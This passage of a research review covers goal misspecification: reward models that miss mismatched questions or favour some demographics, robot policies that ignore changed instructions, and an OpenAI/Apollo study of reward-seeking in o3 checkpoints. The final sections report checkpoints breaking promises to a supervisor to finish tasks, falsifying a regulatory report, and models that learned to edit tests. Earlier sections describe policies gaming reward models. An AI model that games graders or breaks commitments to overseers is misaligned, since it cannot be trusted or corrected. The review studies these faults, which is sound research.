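The results with altered numbers are some evidence that the reward models do use the question. If Jeff's work is 8 miles away, a solution that uses 3 miles is wrong, and its score should fall. A model that judged only the solution's internal coherence would give it the same score with either number, so replacing the numbers is a better test than deleting the question.

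A model could pass this test by checking only that the numbers in the solution also appear in the question. To rule that out, researchers could change the question's words and leave its numbers alone. For example, if the question is edited so that Jeff walks to work but takes the bus home, the 3 and the 5 are still there but the correct answer is half as large. Neither study of mathematical reward models includes an edit like this.

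### Answers paired with the wrong question

Tiwari and colleagues ran similar tests on two process reward models, one of them from the same Skywork family that Xu and colleagues used. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
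| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |

The paper's text contradicts the third row. It reports that Skywork reliably penalized unrelated questions, with score changes concentrated around −0.8, while Qwen's scores mostly stayed the same. The averages put the two models in the opposite order. Given Skywork's mean and its standard deviation of 0.25, at most 15% of its changes could be −0.8 or lower. The text and the averages can't both be right, so the study doesn't settle which model is better at detecting a mismatch.

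Whichever account is right, at least one of the models often gave a high score to a solution of a different problem. On average, both models penalized altered numbers more than an unrelated question, although the solution is wrong in both cases. Qwen's scores fell by 0.85 when the numbers changed, so they could have fallen by more than the 0.32 they did when the question was unrelated. This fits a model that compares numbers and doesn't check whether the solution addresses the problem.

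General-purpose reward models do much better. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each answer under its own prompt and under four random prompts from the same dataset. Under the random prompts, the average score fell by more than 3 standard deviations for five of the six models and by 1.1 for the sixth, Tulu-3. Answers scored highest under their own prompt 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Prompts on a related topic that asked for something else lowered the scores less, by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations.

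As a control, the researchers put the same generic reply under all the prompts. The original prompt then won only 19% to 21% of the time, so it had no advantage of its own, and the penalty must come from the mismatch between prompt and answer. Models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss acquire this penalty even though the loss doesn't require it, since it never compares the same answer under two questions.

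The size of the penalty depends on small details of the input. Leaving out the marker that ends the answer reduced the penalty by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four of the five main models that use such a marker. An experimenter who left it out by mistake could remove most of the effect and wrongly conclude that a model ignores its prompts.

### Scores that change when they shouldn't

Reward models also react to things that don't affect the quality of an answer. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 reward models with ten edits, five to the prompt and five to the answers. For each pair of a better and a worse answer, they calculated the Bradley–Terry probability that the model assigns to the better one, before and after the edit. Any offset shared by the two answers' scores cancels in this probability. They then tested whether the average probability had fallen,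 correcting for multiple tests.

On ordinary conversations, a significant drop was common after some edits and rare after others:

| Edit | Models with a significant drop, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Translate the answers | 22 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 20 |
| Add an irrelevant web link to the prompt | 13 |
| Add typing errors to the prompt | 11 |
| Reformat the answers with headings and lists | 9 |
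| Make the answers longer | 4 |

The first two edits can damage an answer, so some of those drops may be reasonable, but that doesn't justify the effect of a random web link. Reward models may still be biased toward long answers despite the low figure for length, because the edit lengthens both answers and the bias would appear when only one is longer. Earlier work by Singhal and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues cite, found a strong correlation between length and score.

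Scores for mathematics and code were more stable than scores for conversation and safety. This agrees with tests by Tiwari and colleagues, in which rewording, padding or shortening a solution changed the average score by at most 0.04.

An adversary can find much worse cases. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) rewrites a few words at a time until a reward model prefers the worse answer. It also adds to the better answer a warning that the response may be harmful, and to the worse answer a sentence calling the response helpful and safe. Because the search continues until the preference flips, its successes show that such cases exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use. The added sentences also aren't entirely neutral, since a false warning makes an answer worse.

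Some of these reactions concern who is asking. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a person as black or white, or as female or male. They kept the pairs whose right response should be the same, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a widely used reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored each answer with both versions of the prompt. They analyzed only answers with no racial or gendered words that would need changing, so the answer was identical both times.

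The same answer scored higher under the white prompt 69.0% of the time and higher under the male prompt 73.8% of the time. The average advantage depended on which prompt the answer was originally written for:

| Advantage of the first prompt | All answers | Written for the first prompt | Written for the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| White over black | 0.243 | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Male over female | 0.236 | 0.379 | 0.088 |

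Demir and colleagues split this into two effects. One is a constant preference of about 0.24 for white and male prompts. It cancels in GRPO, but if a dataset were filtered across prompts, answers to white and male users would be more likely to be kept. The other is a bonus for answers written for the prompt being scored, and it doesn't cancel. If one answer was written for the male prompt and another for the female prompt, switching from the female to the male prompt shifts the gap between their scores by 0.379 − 0.088 = 0.29 in favor of the first answer. GRPO therefore rewards a policy for treating the two users differently, even when the right answer is the same for both.

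### What a policy learns from these scores

If a reward depended only on the answer, the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring answer to every question. Tiwari and colleagues saw almost exactly this when they used GRPO to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The only reward came from a process reward model. With the Qwen reward model, the score reached its maximum within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

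This reward model identifies the first wrong step, and the researchers used the lowest step score as the reward. A sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no wrong step, whatever the question is. The reward model responded strongly to altered numbers in the earlier test, but an answer without numbers has none to compare with the question. A reward model can therefore use the question when it scores ordinary solutions and still reward an answer unrelated to the question.

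With a 1.5B Skywork reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The policy wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers took the policy's solutions to problems from the following year's competition and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rewording. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

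The other 57% may come from flaws in the reward model that rewording doesn't affect. It doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy stayed near zero. The main evidence of a fault is that wrong solutions received rising scores. Low accuracy alone doesn't prove much, because AIME problems may be too hard for such a small model to learn even from a perfect reward.

These results also show that testing a reward model on ordinary text can understate how much wording affects its scores. Rewording ordinary solutions had changed the 7B Skywork model's scores by an average of 0.02. The trained policy's solutions lost 0.17 when reworded, although that experiment used the smaller reward model. Training had moved the policy toward unusual texts whose scores depend more on wording.

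Searching directly for such text can be even more effective. Tiwari and colleagues optimized a string of 100 tokens to raise the scores of flawed solutions. Adding it to eight solutions not used in the search raised the 1.5B model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The 7B Skywork model's score rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the Qwen model's score fell. The strings were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "therefore".

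Demir and colleagues found that the demographic bias also carries over to the language model being trained. They first fine-tuned a model only on conversations that don't refer to people, and it treated the paired prompts nearly alike. After 1,000 steps of ordinary GRPO, it gave more helpful answers but treated the groups less equally on two fairness benchmarks. AI judges also rated its open-ended answers lower on all four of the study's measures, including whether the advice and tone would stay the same for another group.

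The researchers then changed the reward to penalize differences between the groups. Their most successful version takes the answers written for both groups, swaps the demographic words where necessary, and scores all of them under the same prompt, so the offset cancels. This slowed the growth of the bias and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, but it did not restore the equal treatment of the starting model.

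Zang and colleagues looked for the same link across ten reward models, five that had been stable in their tests and five that had not. With each one, they trained one policy on clean data and another on data with the ten kinds of edit. The less stable the reward model, the more often the policy trained on edited data lost to the other in comparisons judged by GPT-5, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Choosing models from the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation, and ten models is a small sample, but the direction is consistent with the other experiments. Xu and colleagues point to similar evidence for length from Dubois and colleagues, who observed that language models tend to write longer answers after reinforcement learning.

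These are all cases of goal misspecification, since the policies learned what the scores rewarded. Their behavior doesn't show whether they represent the score itself as a goal. Researchers have tested that possibility more directly in OpenAI's o3.

### Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders on reward models

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* chooses its edits by saliency, measured as the gradient of the score with respect to each word of an answer. GPT-4o rewords the places with the largest gradients, and the process repeats on the new text until the reward model's preference flips. The saliency scores only suggest where to edit, and the reward model's new preference shows whether the edit worked. Rewriting randomly chosen words for comparison would show how much the gradients help.

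The paper also looks for signs of these flips inside the reward models by training a classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder to distinguish altered pairs of answers from the originals. For paraphrases that had flipped the preference of a Skywork model based on Llama 3.1, the classifier was 94.6% accurate with these features and 50.9% accurate with the raw activations, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference may come partly from averaging the activations over all the words of an answer, which can blur them. The autoencoder extracts its features before this averaging.

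Detecting a flip was much easier than reversing it. For the same model, suppressing the suspicious features restored the right preference in 29.5% of the paraphrased pairs, and a learned correction to the score did so in 20.5%. The correction restored it in 81.3% of the pairs with added warnings and endorsements. Scoring individual words by their contribution to the suspicious features consistently picked out the added sentences but gave diffuse results for paraphrases.

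An investigator could check whether a reward model ignores the question by making a saliency map of the question's words, but the map is hard to interpret. The training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so the model can add any offset to both scores without changing the loss. If it adds 5 points to every answer to a question about Italy, the word "Italy" will be bright on the map even if the model ranks the answers without regard to the question. Mapping the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question avoids this problem because the offset cancels.

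## Robot policies that do not follow a changed instruction

A robot policy can act without using its instruction, much as a reward model can give an answer a high score without using the question. *Vision-language-action models* (VLAs) take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and output movements for a robot's arm and gripper. Developers usually start with a model trained on pictures and text from the internet, then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks. In Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T, another network, the *action expert*, turns the model's internal activations into movements.

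Many studies of VLAs use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its four main suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each, such as picking up the ketchup and placing it in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks repeat the training tasks, with the same instructions and the same objects in slightly different positions. Leading models complete over 95% of the test tasks.

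### Reworded, blank and nonsense instructions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on versions of LIBERO altered in seven ways. Moving the camera lowered success by an average of 62 percentage points, and changing the arm's starting pose lowered it by 60. Rewording the instructions lowered it by only 25. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 81.5%.

The models' success with reworded instructions had three possible explanations: they understood the new wording, they matched a few keywords, or they hardly used the instruction. Fei and colleagues thought keyword matching unlikely, because replacing the keywords did little harm. They then gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success on the Object suite barely changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell nearly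 to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. OpenVLA-OFT did fairly well with task-preserving edits, such as rewording, only because it made much the same movements as it did after task-changing edits, such as asking for the tomato sauce.

*LIBERO-PRO* replaced an instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with "xxx" or "fdsgfdsgsd", and the robot arm made nearly the same movements. When the bottle was removed, the gripper closed on the air where the bottle usually stood. Both examples come from one task. Nonsense or blank instructions also don't call for any other action, so doing the scene's usual task is a reasonable guess, whereas it would be wrong if the instruction asked for another object.

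Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a policy without any instructions. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO:

| Suite | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
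| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so a policy that can't read the instruction picks the right task only by chance, one time in ten. Like the language model trained on hypotheses alone, this policy shows only that the data contains a shortcut.

### A request for another object

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces 50 new tasks for LIBERO's scenes. It reports how often the gripper touched the requested object and how often it touched the object from the scene's usual task. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7% of trials and the usual one in 83.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 30.8% and 65.6%.

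To test whether the robots failed because they couldn't perform the new tasks, the researchers removed the usual object from one set of scenes and gave the same instructions. Averaged over three models, the gripper then touched the requested object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%, and the robots completed 40.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0%. This control shows that the robots could often have followed the instructions but went for the familiar object instead. The familiar object doesn't explain the tasks they still failed after it was removed.

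In *Encoded but Not in Control* (October 2026), Jiang, Cao and colleagues ran a cleaner version of this test. (They are a different team from the one that rebuilt published charts.) They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two *world-action models*, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. They changed only the name of the object to pick up, keeping the scene, the robot's starting position and the destination the same. Every requested object was visible and within reach, and in the simulated tests each also appeared in the training data.

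| Policy | Went for requested object | Completed requested task | Went for original object | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
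| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

In simulation, the policies almost always went for one of the two objects, and they usually finished the original task. Like the sphere agent, they were competent but excessively invariant.

The test doesn't show what the policies were pursuing, because the original object was still in its usual place. A robot that seeks the ketchup would behave the same way as one that repeats a memorized movement. Moving the original object while asking for another one would help distinguish them. The gripper that closed on air suggests a memorized movement, which is closer to a fixed rule than a goal. However, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that π0.5, on a real arm, did go to an object they had moved by 10 to 15 centimeters.

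### The words still affect the movements

The simple conclusion would be that these policies ignore language. If that were true, any instruction would produce the same success rate. Jiang and colleagues checked by replacing words in the instruction with random nouns, or the whole instruction with a random sentence such as "Please inspect the hollow umbrella carefully." They counted a trial as a success if the robot completed the original task:

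| Suite | Instruction | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Original | 98.2% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Object | Random nouns | 96.6% | 94.4% | 92.6% | 83.4% |
| Object | Random sentence | 64.9% | 52.8% | 87.0% | 49.2% |
| Goal | Original | 98.0% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Goal | Random nouns | 81.5% | 75.2% | 49.0% | 61.4% |
| Goal | Random sentence | 11.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 12.0% |

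Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered success by 13 to 50 points even in the Object suite, where the scene is enough to identify the task. The test that swapped in random nouns is less informative because the published list of words to replace doesn't include "ketchup", "milk" or "soup", so about half of the Object instructions apparently still named the right object.

A random sentence is also unlike anything in the training data, so it could disrupt a policy even if the policy doesn't understand it. The Goal suite is better evidence that the policies can use an instruction's meaning. Each policy had trained on all of LIBERO, and with the original instructions it completed at least 97% of the Goal tasks, which it could not have done from the scene alone. The same trained network therefore follows instructions in one scene and fails to follow a changed one in another. These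 policies use language where training required it, but elsewhere the object's name has little effect on which object they pick up.

Models also differ in how much they need an instruction. In tests by Grant and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT completed 96% of Object trials with a blank instruction. A smaller model, SmolVLA, completed none of 500 with a blank instruction, but succeeded 89.2% of the time with the correct one. A model can also use an instruction without understanding it. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% when they told it to.

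### What the internal methods added

Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of π0.5 and GR00T, and the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, even though the robot usually went for something else. The networks therefore encoded which object was requested, which a test of behavior alone could not have shown. This is evidence against the explanation that the robot fails because the object's name gets lost inside the network.

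But the probes' task was easy, because they read the activations at the positions of the instruction's own words, which include the object's name. Their success shows that the network kept the name, but not that it connected "BBQ sauce" with the right bottle. In one example the researchers show, the request had changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the new name still fell on the tomato sauce. If this is typical, the problem lies in linking the name to the object, but one example can't establish that it is typical.

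The researchers also estimated how much each type of input contributes to the action expert through attention. Instructions accounted for 26% to 28% of the total in π0.5 on LIBERO and about 10% on the real robot. For GR00T, the corresponding figures were 18% to 23% and 13.5%. These shares are smaller than those of the dominant inputs, but they don't explain the failure, because the size of a contribution doesn't show whether it affects which bottle the robot chooses.

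A third analysis compared π0.5's activations before and after training on LIBERO. Before training, instructions that named the same object tended to produce similar activations. Afterward, activations in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene. This fits the robot's behavior, but Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it causes the failure.

To find causes, researchers have to change the activations. In *activation patching*, they run the policy with an altered instruction but restore the activations from the original run at one layer. If this changes the error in the predicted movement, that layer carries information that affects the prediction. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) applied this method to the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They also tried *attribution patching*, which takes less compute because it estimates the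 same effect from gradients.

The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.946 for GR00T but only 0.089 for π0.5. When the researchers reversed a direction in π0.5's instruction, such as by changing "left" to "right", attribution patching gave the effect the wrong sign. As with saliency maps, gradients can be misleading when a change is large.

In GR00T, reversing a direction in the instruction had some of the largest estimated effects on the predicted movement, although the activations changed comparatively little overall. Measuring only the change in activations would therefore have underestimated the edit's effect. The study compared every prediction with the original demonstration and did not let the robot act. It shows that the words influence the predicted movement, but not whether the robot follows the changed instruction, which the behavioral test does show.

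Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them into the action expert during complete runs of another. By their measure, the arm's movements matched the first task 99.6% of the time. But the edit covered the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, so it came close to replaying the first task's movements and reveals little about how the policy normally chooses a task.

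In a more informative experiment, the researchers gave the policies no instruction and edited the activations at the positions where the instruction would have been. In four of five models, this made the robot choose the right task again, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. Activations at those positions can therefore control what the robot does. The exception, OpenVLA-OFT, has no separate action expert.

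### Scenes that predict their tasks

The cause probably lies in how people collect robot data. An operator typically sets up a scene and demonstrates one task in it many times, so a policy can learn the task from the scene and never need the instruction. Lian and colleagues express this in terms of information. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much the action reveals about the instruction once the scene is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is, given the scene. If every scene in the training data has only one task, the right side is zero, so the demonstrations contain no information about how a different instruction should change the action. If ten equally common tasks share a scene, as in the Goal suite, the limit is about 3.3 bits.

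The obvious remedy is to demonstrate several tasks in each scene. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, did this for LIBERO's layouts. Extra training data raised success on a new task from 0% to 90% when they trained on one task, but only to 28% when they trained on many. Fang and colleagues tried the remedy on a real robot arm. They gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations of each scene's usual task and zero, one or two of each alternative. Across four alternative tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the task, 8 with one and 22 with two.

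They also developed a method that strengthens the effect of the instruction while the robot is running. It computes one action with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

With ω = 1.5, π0.5 touched the requested object in 40.5% of the simulated trials, up from 30.8%. The figure rose to 46.3% when a separately trained network without language supplied the second action. If the instruction had no effect on the movement, the two actions would be the same and there would be no difference between them to exaggerate.

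Lian and colleagues instead changed the training. Their method rewards the policy when its internal action representations make the instruction easier to predict than the scene alone does. This raised the success rate on RoboCasa from 47.8% to 52.6%, and the number of successful trials with real vegetables from 71 to 97 out of 120.

Visual shortcuts may not be the whole problem. Liu and colleagues, whose paired instructions appeared at the start, tested four language models that received a robot's situation as text and chose among listed actions. *Decision invariance* is the share of task-preserving pairs in which both actions were correct, and *decision sensitivity* is the same share for task-changing pairs:

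| Model | Decision invariance | Decision sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 96.1% | 84.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 81.4% | 66.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.7% | 47.1% |

All four models were better at keeping a correct action than at changing it, even without images to distract them. Three are small, older models, and none controlled a robot, so the gap may be different in a VLA.

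### Training for both invariance and sensitivity

A reward for completing the task doesn't tell a policy which changes to ignore. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, add this information during reinforcement learning. For each camera image o, they make a task-preserving version o⁺, which removes irrelevant objects and changes the background, and a task-changing version o⁻, in which the target object has moved or turned. They then minimize

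L = L_RL + α·D(o, o⁺) − β·min(c, D(o, o⁻))

where L_RL is the ordinary training loss and D measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between two images. The second term penalizes the policy for reacting to the irrelevant change, and the third rewards it for reacting to the relevant one. The cap c keeps the policy from exaggerating its reactions without limit.

In a simulator, the policies had to place an object on a plate among distracting objects. The researchers tested them with unfamiliar table textures, lighting, object positions and clutter. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the method raised average success from 77.9% to 87.0% for OpenVLA and from 46.3% to 62.9% for π0.5. In a further test with π0.5, the researchers trained on camera rotations of up to 20 degrees. At 28 degrees, success was 32.9% with a version of the method and 20.6% without it.

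They also trained π0.5 with each term separately:

| Training | New object positions | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.5% | 46.3% |
| With the sensitivity term | 53.3% | 48.0% |
| With the invariance term | 67.9% | 58.9% |
| With both terms | 69.4% | 62.9% |

Most of the gain came from the invariance term. The sensitivity term alone did not help with new object positions, although it trains the policy to react to that kind of change. This is probably because it rewards any change in the action, whether or not the new action is right. The policy has to learn the right action from the ordinary reward.

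Peng and colleagues edited only images, and only in simulation, so their results don't show whether the method would make a robot follow a changed instruction. The same formula could use a reworded instruction as the task-preserving version and a request for another object as the task-changing one. Training would also need to reward the policy for fetching the newly requested object, since otherwise the policy could satisfy the sensitivity term by moving differently toward the old one.

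## OpenAI's o3 and its beliefs about the grader

A robot that fetches the wrong bottle visibly fails, but a language model could have the wrong goal and still do everything its developers want, as long as its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards the same things. A model whose goal is to serve its developers will write code that works, and so will a model whose only goal is a high score, because the grader tests the code. The two behave differently only if they believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

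In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research created such disagreements in versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scoring program in a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use. An agent that circles in a boat-racing game to collect points instead of finishing the race doesn't count, because it doesn't represent a grader. Calling a system reward-seeking is therefore a stronger claim than saying it has a behavioral objective, which it can have without representing any goal.

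The models tested were *checkpoints*, copies saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant only to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results describe these intermediate versions, not the o3 that OpenAI released.

Some checkpoints reasoned openly about graders. In one example the researchers picked out, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewards even numbers. The model decided to satisfy the grader and answered 4. Such reasoning is a poor basis for measurement, though, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and long reasoning often covers so many possibilities that nobody can tell which one led to the action.

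### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers changed the model's beliefs instead of its input. In *synthetic document finetuning*, they train a model on machine-written articles, memos and forum threads that all treat a false claim as true, until the model does too. Marks and colleagues had used similar documents to build the misaligned model for their auditing test.

To measure reward-seeking, the researchers make two copies of a checkpoint. One trains on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other trains on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions. The first copy will use them more often if the copies follow the grader, and the second will if they follow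 the leadership. If neither preference affects the copies, the rates will be the same.

About 4,600 documents describe each party's preference, with nearly equal amounts of text for each. The documents never describe how AI models respond, since a copy could otherwise just imitate those models.

The experiment depends on a conflict between two parties. In early experiments, the researchers instilled only one party's preference, and behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents named. The models' reasoning showed why. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that an EU regulation required comprehensions, concluded the leadership would want to comply, and wrote them. A model that cares only about its users could likewise take the grader's preference as a hint about what users want.

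The researchers repeated the comparison with two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. None of the three style choices has a right answer. The researchers also added two more parties, the users of language models and a fictional EU law that they expected to have little influence.

### Why the beliefs are not in the prompt

Stating the two preferences in the prompt would take much less work, but a model might not believe that OpenAI's leadership cares about quotation marks. It might also recognize the conflict as a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want. GPT-5.5 did this in one example, submitting the users' preferred style.

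Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the preferences in the prompt. The o3 checkpoints often disregarded these preferences unless instructed to think about them. With that instruction, both the early and the late checkpoint favored the grader, but the grader's lead didn't consistently grow with training. When the preferences were in the user's message, its lead over users rose from 56 to 69 percentage points, while its lead over the leadership fell from 50 to 48. When the preferences were elsewhere in the prompt, the leads were larger in the early checkpoint.

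GPT-5.5's results were even less stable. When the researchers added one irrelevant line hinting at a hidden task, its gaps in favor of the grader fell from 40 and 19 points to −5 and −9, so the measurement isn't reliable. The researchers also fault the prompt method for not showing a rise in reward-seeking during training. That argument is weaker, because the study was meant to find out whether reward-seeking rises.

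When a belief about the grader's preference is trained into the model, the prompt contains no words about that preference. A saliency map of the prompt therefore can't highlight it, even if it decides the answer.

### Tests on models with known targets

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time. For example, the version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and users didn't than when users wanted them and the grader didn't.

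On the other three sets of tasks, the method wrongly suggested that the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers blame weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and the training moved it toward users on all four sets. But an investigator who didn't know the training target would have been misled. The method is therefore more trustworthy for comparing versions of a model than for deciding whether a single version favors users or the grader. Biases in the documents also matter less in such comparisons, because every version trains on the same documents.

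Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, supplied a second check. It had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, on programming tasks where only passing the tests earned a reward, and both learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured the average gap in favor of the grader on comprehensions:

| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
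| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood's researchers had already judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more thoroughly, which fits the larger increase. The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, so training on one way to get reward seems to have made the model more responsive in general to whatever the grader rewards. But nobody knows what these two models were pursuing, so this check is weaker than one with a planted target.

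### What changed during o3's training

The researchers trained 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and both directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in favor of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three other parties, with a calculated probability of 1.000 in each case.

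The gaps between the other parties changed much less. OpenAI's blog post on the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes them as comparatively flat and near zero. They may not have been completely flat, since the probability that the gap between users and EU law grew was 0.980. The grader's advantage over users probably didn't grow on tasks that included an ethical dilemma, where the probability of growth was only 0.171.

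The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, a model needs a restricted editing tool to finish a programming task, and a supervisor grants access only if it promises never to use that tool. An honest model has to report that it can't do the task. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

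| Checkpoint | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The pattern was similar in a test where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report.

For coding style, the researchers express such differences in *log-odds*. The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and the gap is

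Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

where logit means log-odds, R is the rate of some feature f, G_f means that the grader wants it, and D_¬f means that the other party wants the opposite. The same formula works for broken promises. For the late checkpoint, ln(0.87/0.13) = 1.90 and ln(0.09/0.91) = −2.31, so the gap is 4.21. For the early one, the log-odds are −0.41 and −1.15, a gap of 0.75. Reversing the two parties' wishes therefore multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training and by about 2 early on. (The paper first adjusts each rate slightly to avoid infinite values, which would lower the late gap to about 4.16.)

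Log-odds help when a habit is already very common or very rare, because its rate has little room to move. A rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41, while a rise from 89% to 99% counts as 2.50. The scale could also exaggerate small changes near the extremes, so the researchers recalculated the coding results with plain percentages and found that the grader's advantage still grew.

### Whose wishes stop mattering

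A model that served OpenAI's leadership should change its behavior when the leadership's wishes are reversed, because that would be a task-changing edit. The late checkpoint instead usually broke its promise when the leadership wanted honesty and the grader didn't reward it, and kept its promise when the leadership wanted the task finished and the grader rewarded honesty.

This shows that the grader mattered more, but not that the leadership didn't matter at all. Suppose that each party's wish shifts the log-odds of breaking the promise by a fixed weight, g for the grader and d for the leadership, upward if that party wants completion and downward if it wants honesty. Since the two parties always disagree in the study, the gap is 2(g − d). The late checkpoint's gap of 4.21 gives g − d ≈ 2.1, which fits a model that ignores the leadership (g = 2.1, d = 0) but also one that gives it some weight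 (g = 3.1, d = 1):

| Who wants completion | Ignores the leadership | Gives it some weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the grader | 87% | 87% |
| Only the leadership | 9% | 9% |
| Both | 87% | 98% |
| Neither | 9% | 1% |

The study has results only for the top two rows. Copies trained on documents in which the parties agree would show which model is right.

Other results suggest that the leadership's weight is small. In the coding tasks, neither users nor the leadership had much advantage over a fictional EU law. This could also mean that all three have similarly large weights, but it's hard to see why a made-up law would. The late checkpoint's 87% rate of broken promises was also close to its rate before it trained on any documents, so learning that the leadership demands honesty hardly changed its behavior. Learning that the grader rewards honesty lowered the rate to 9%.

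When the researchers asked directly, every o3 checkpoint almost always recalled the grader's preference and usually recalled the other party's. But during the coding tasks, the models' reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences far more often and almost never mentioned anyone else's. Considering the leadership's wishes and overruling them is a different problem from not thinking of them at the right moment, and the paper contains an example of each. In one, a late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would fail an unfinished task, and broke its promise. In the other, it recalled only that the grader preferred single quotes. Both examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show which problem is more common.

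### Other explanations for the rise

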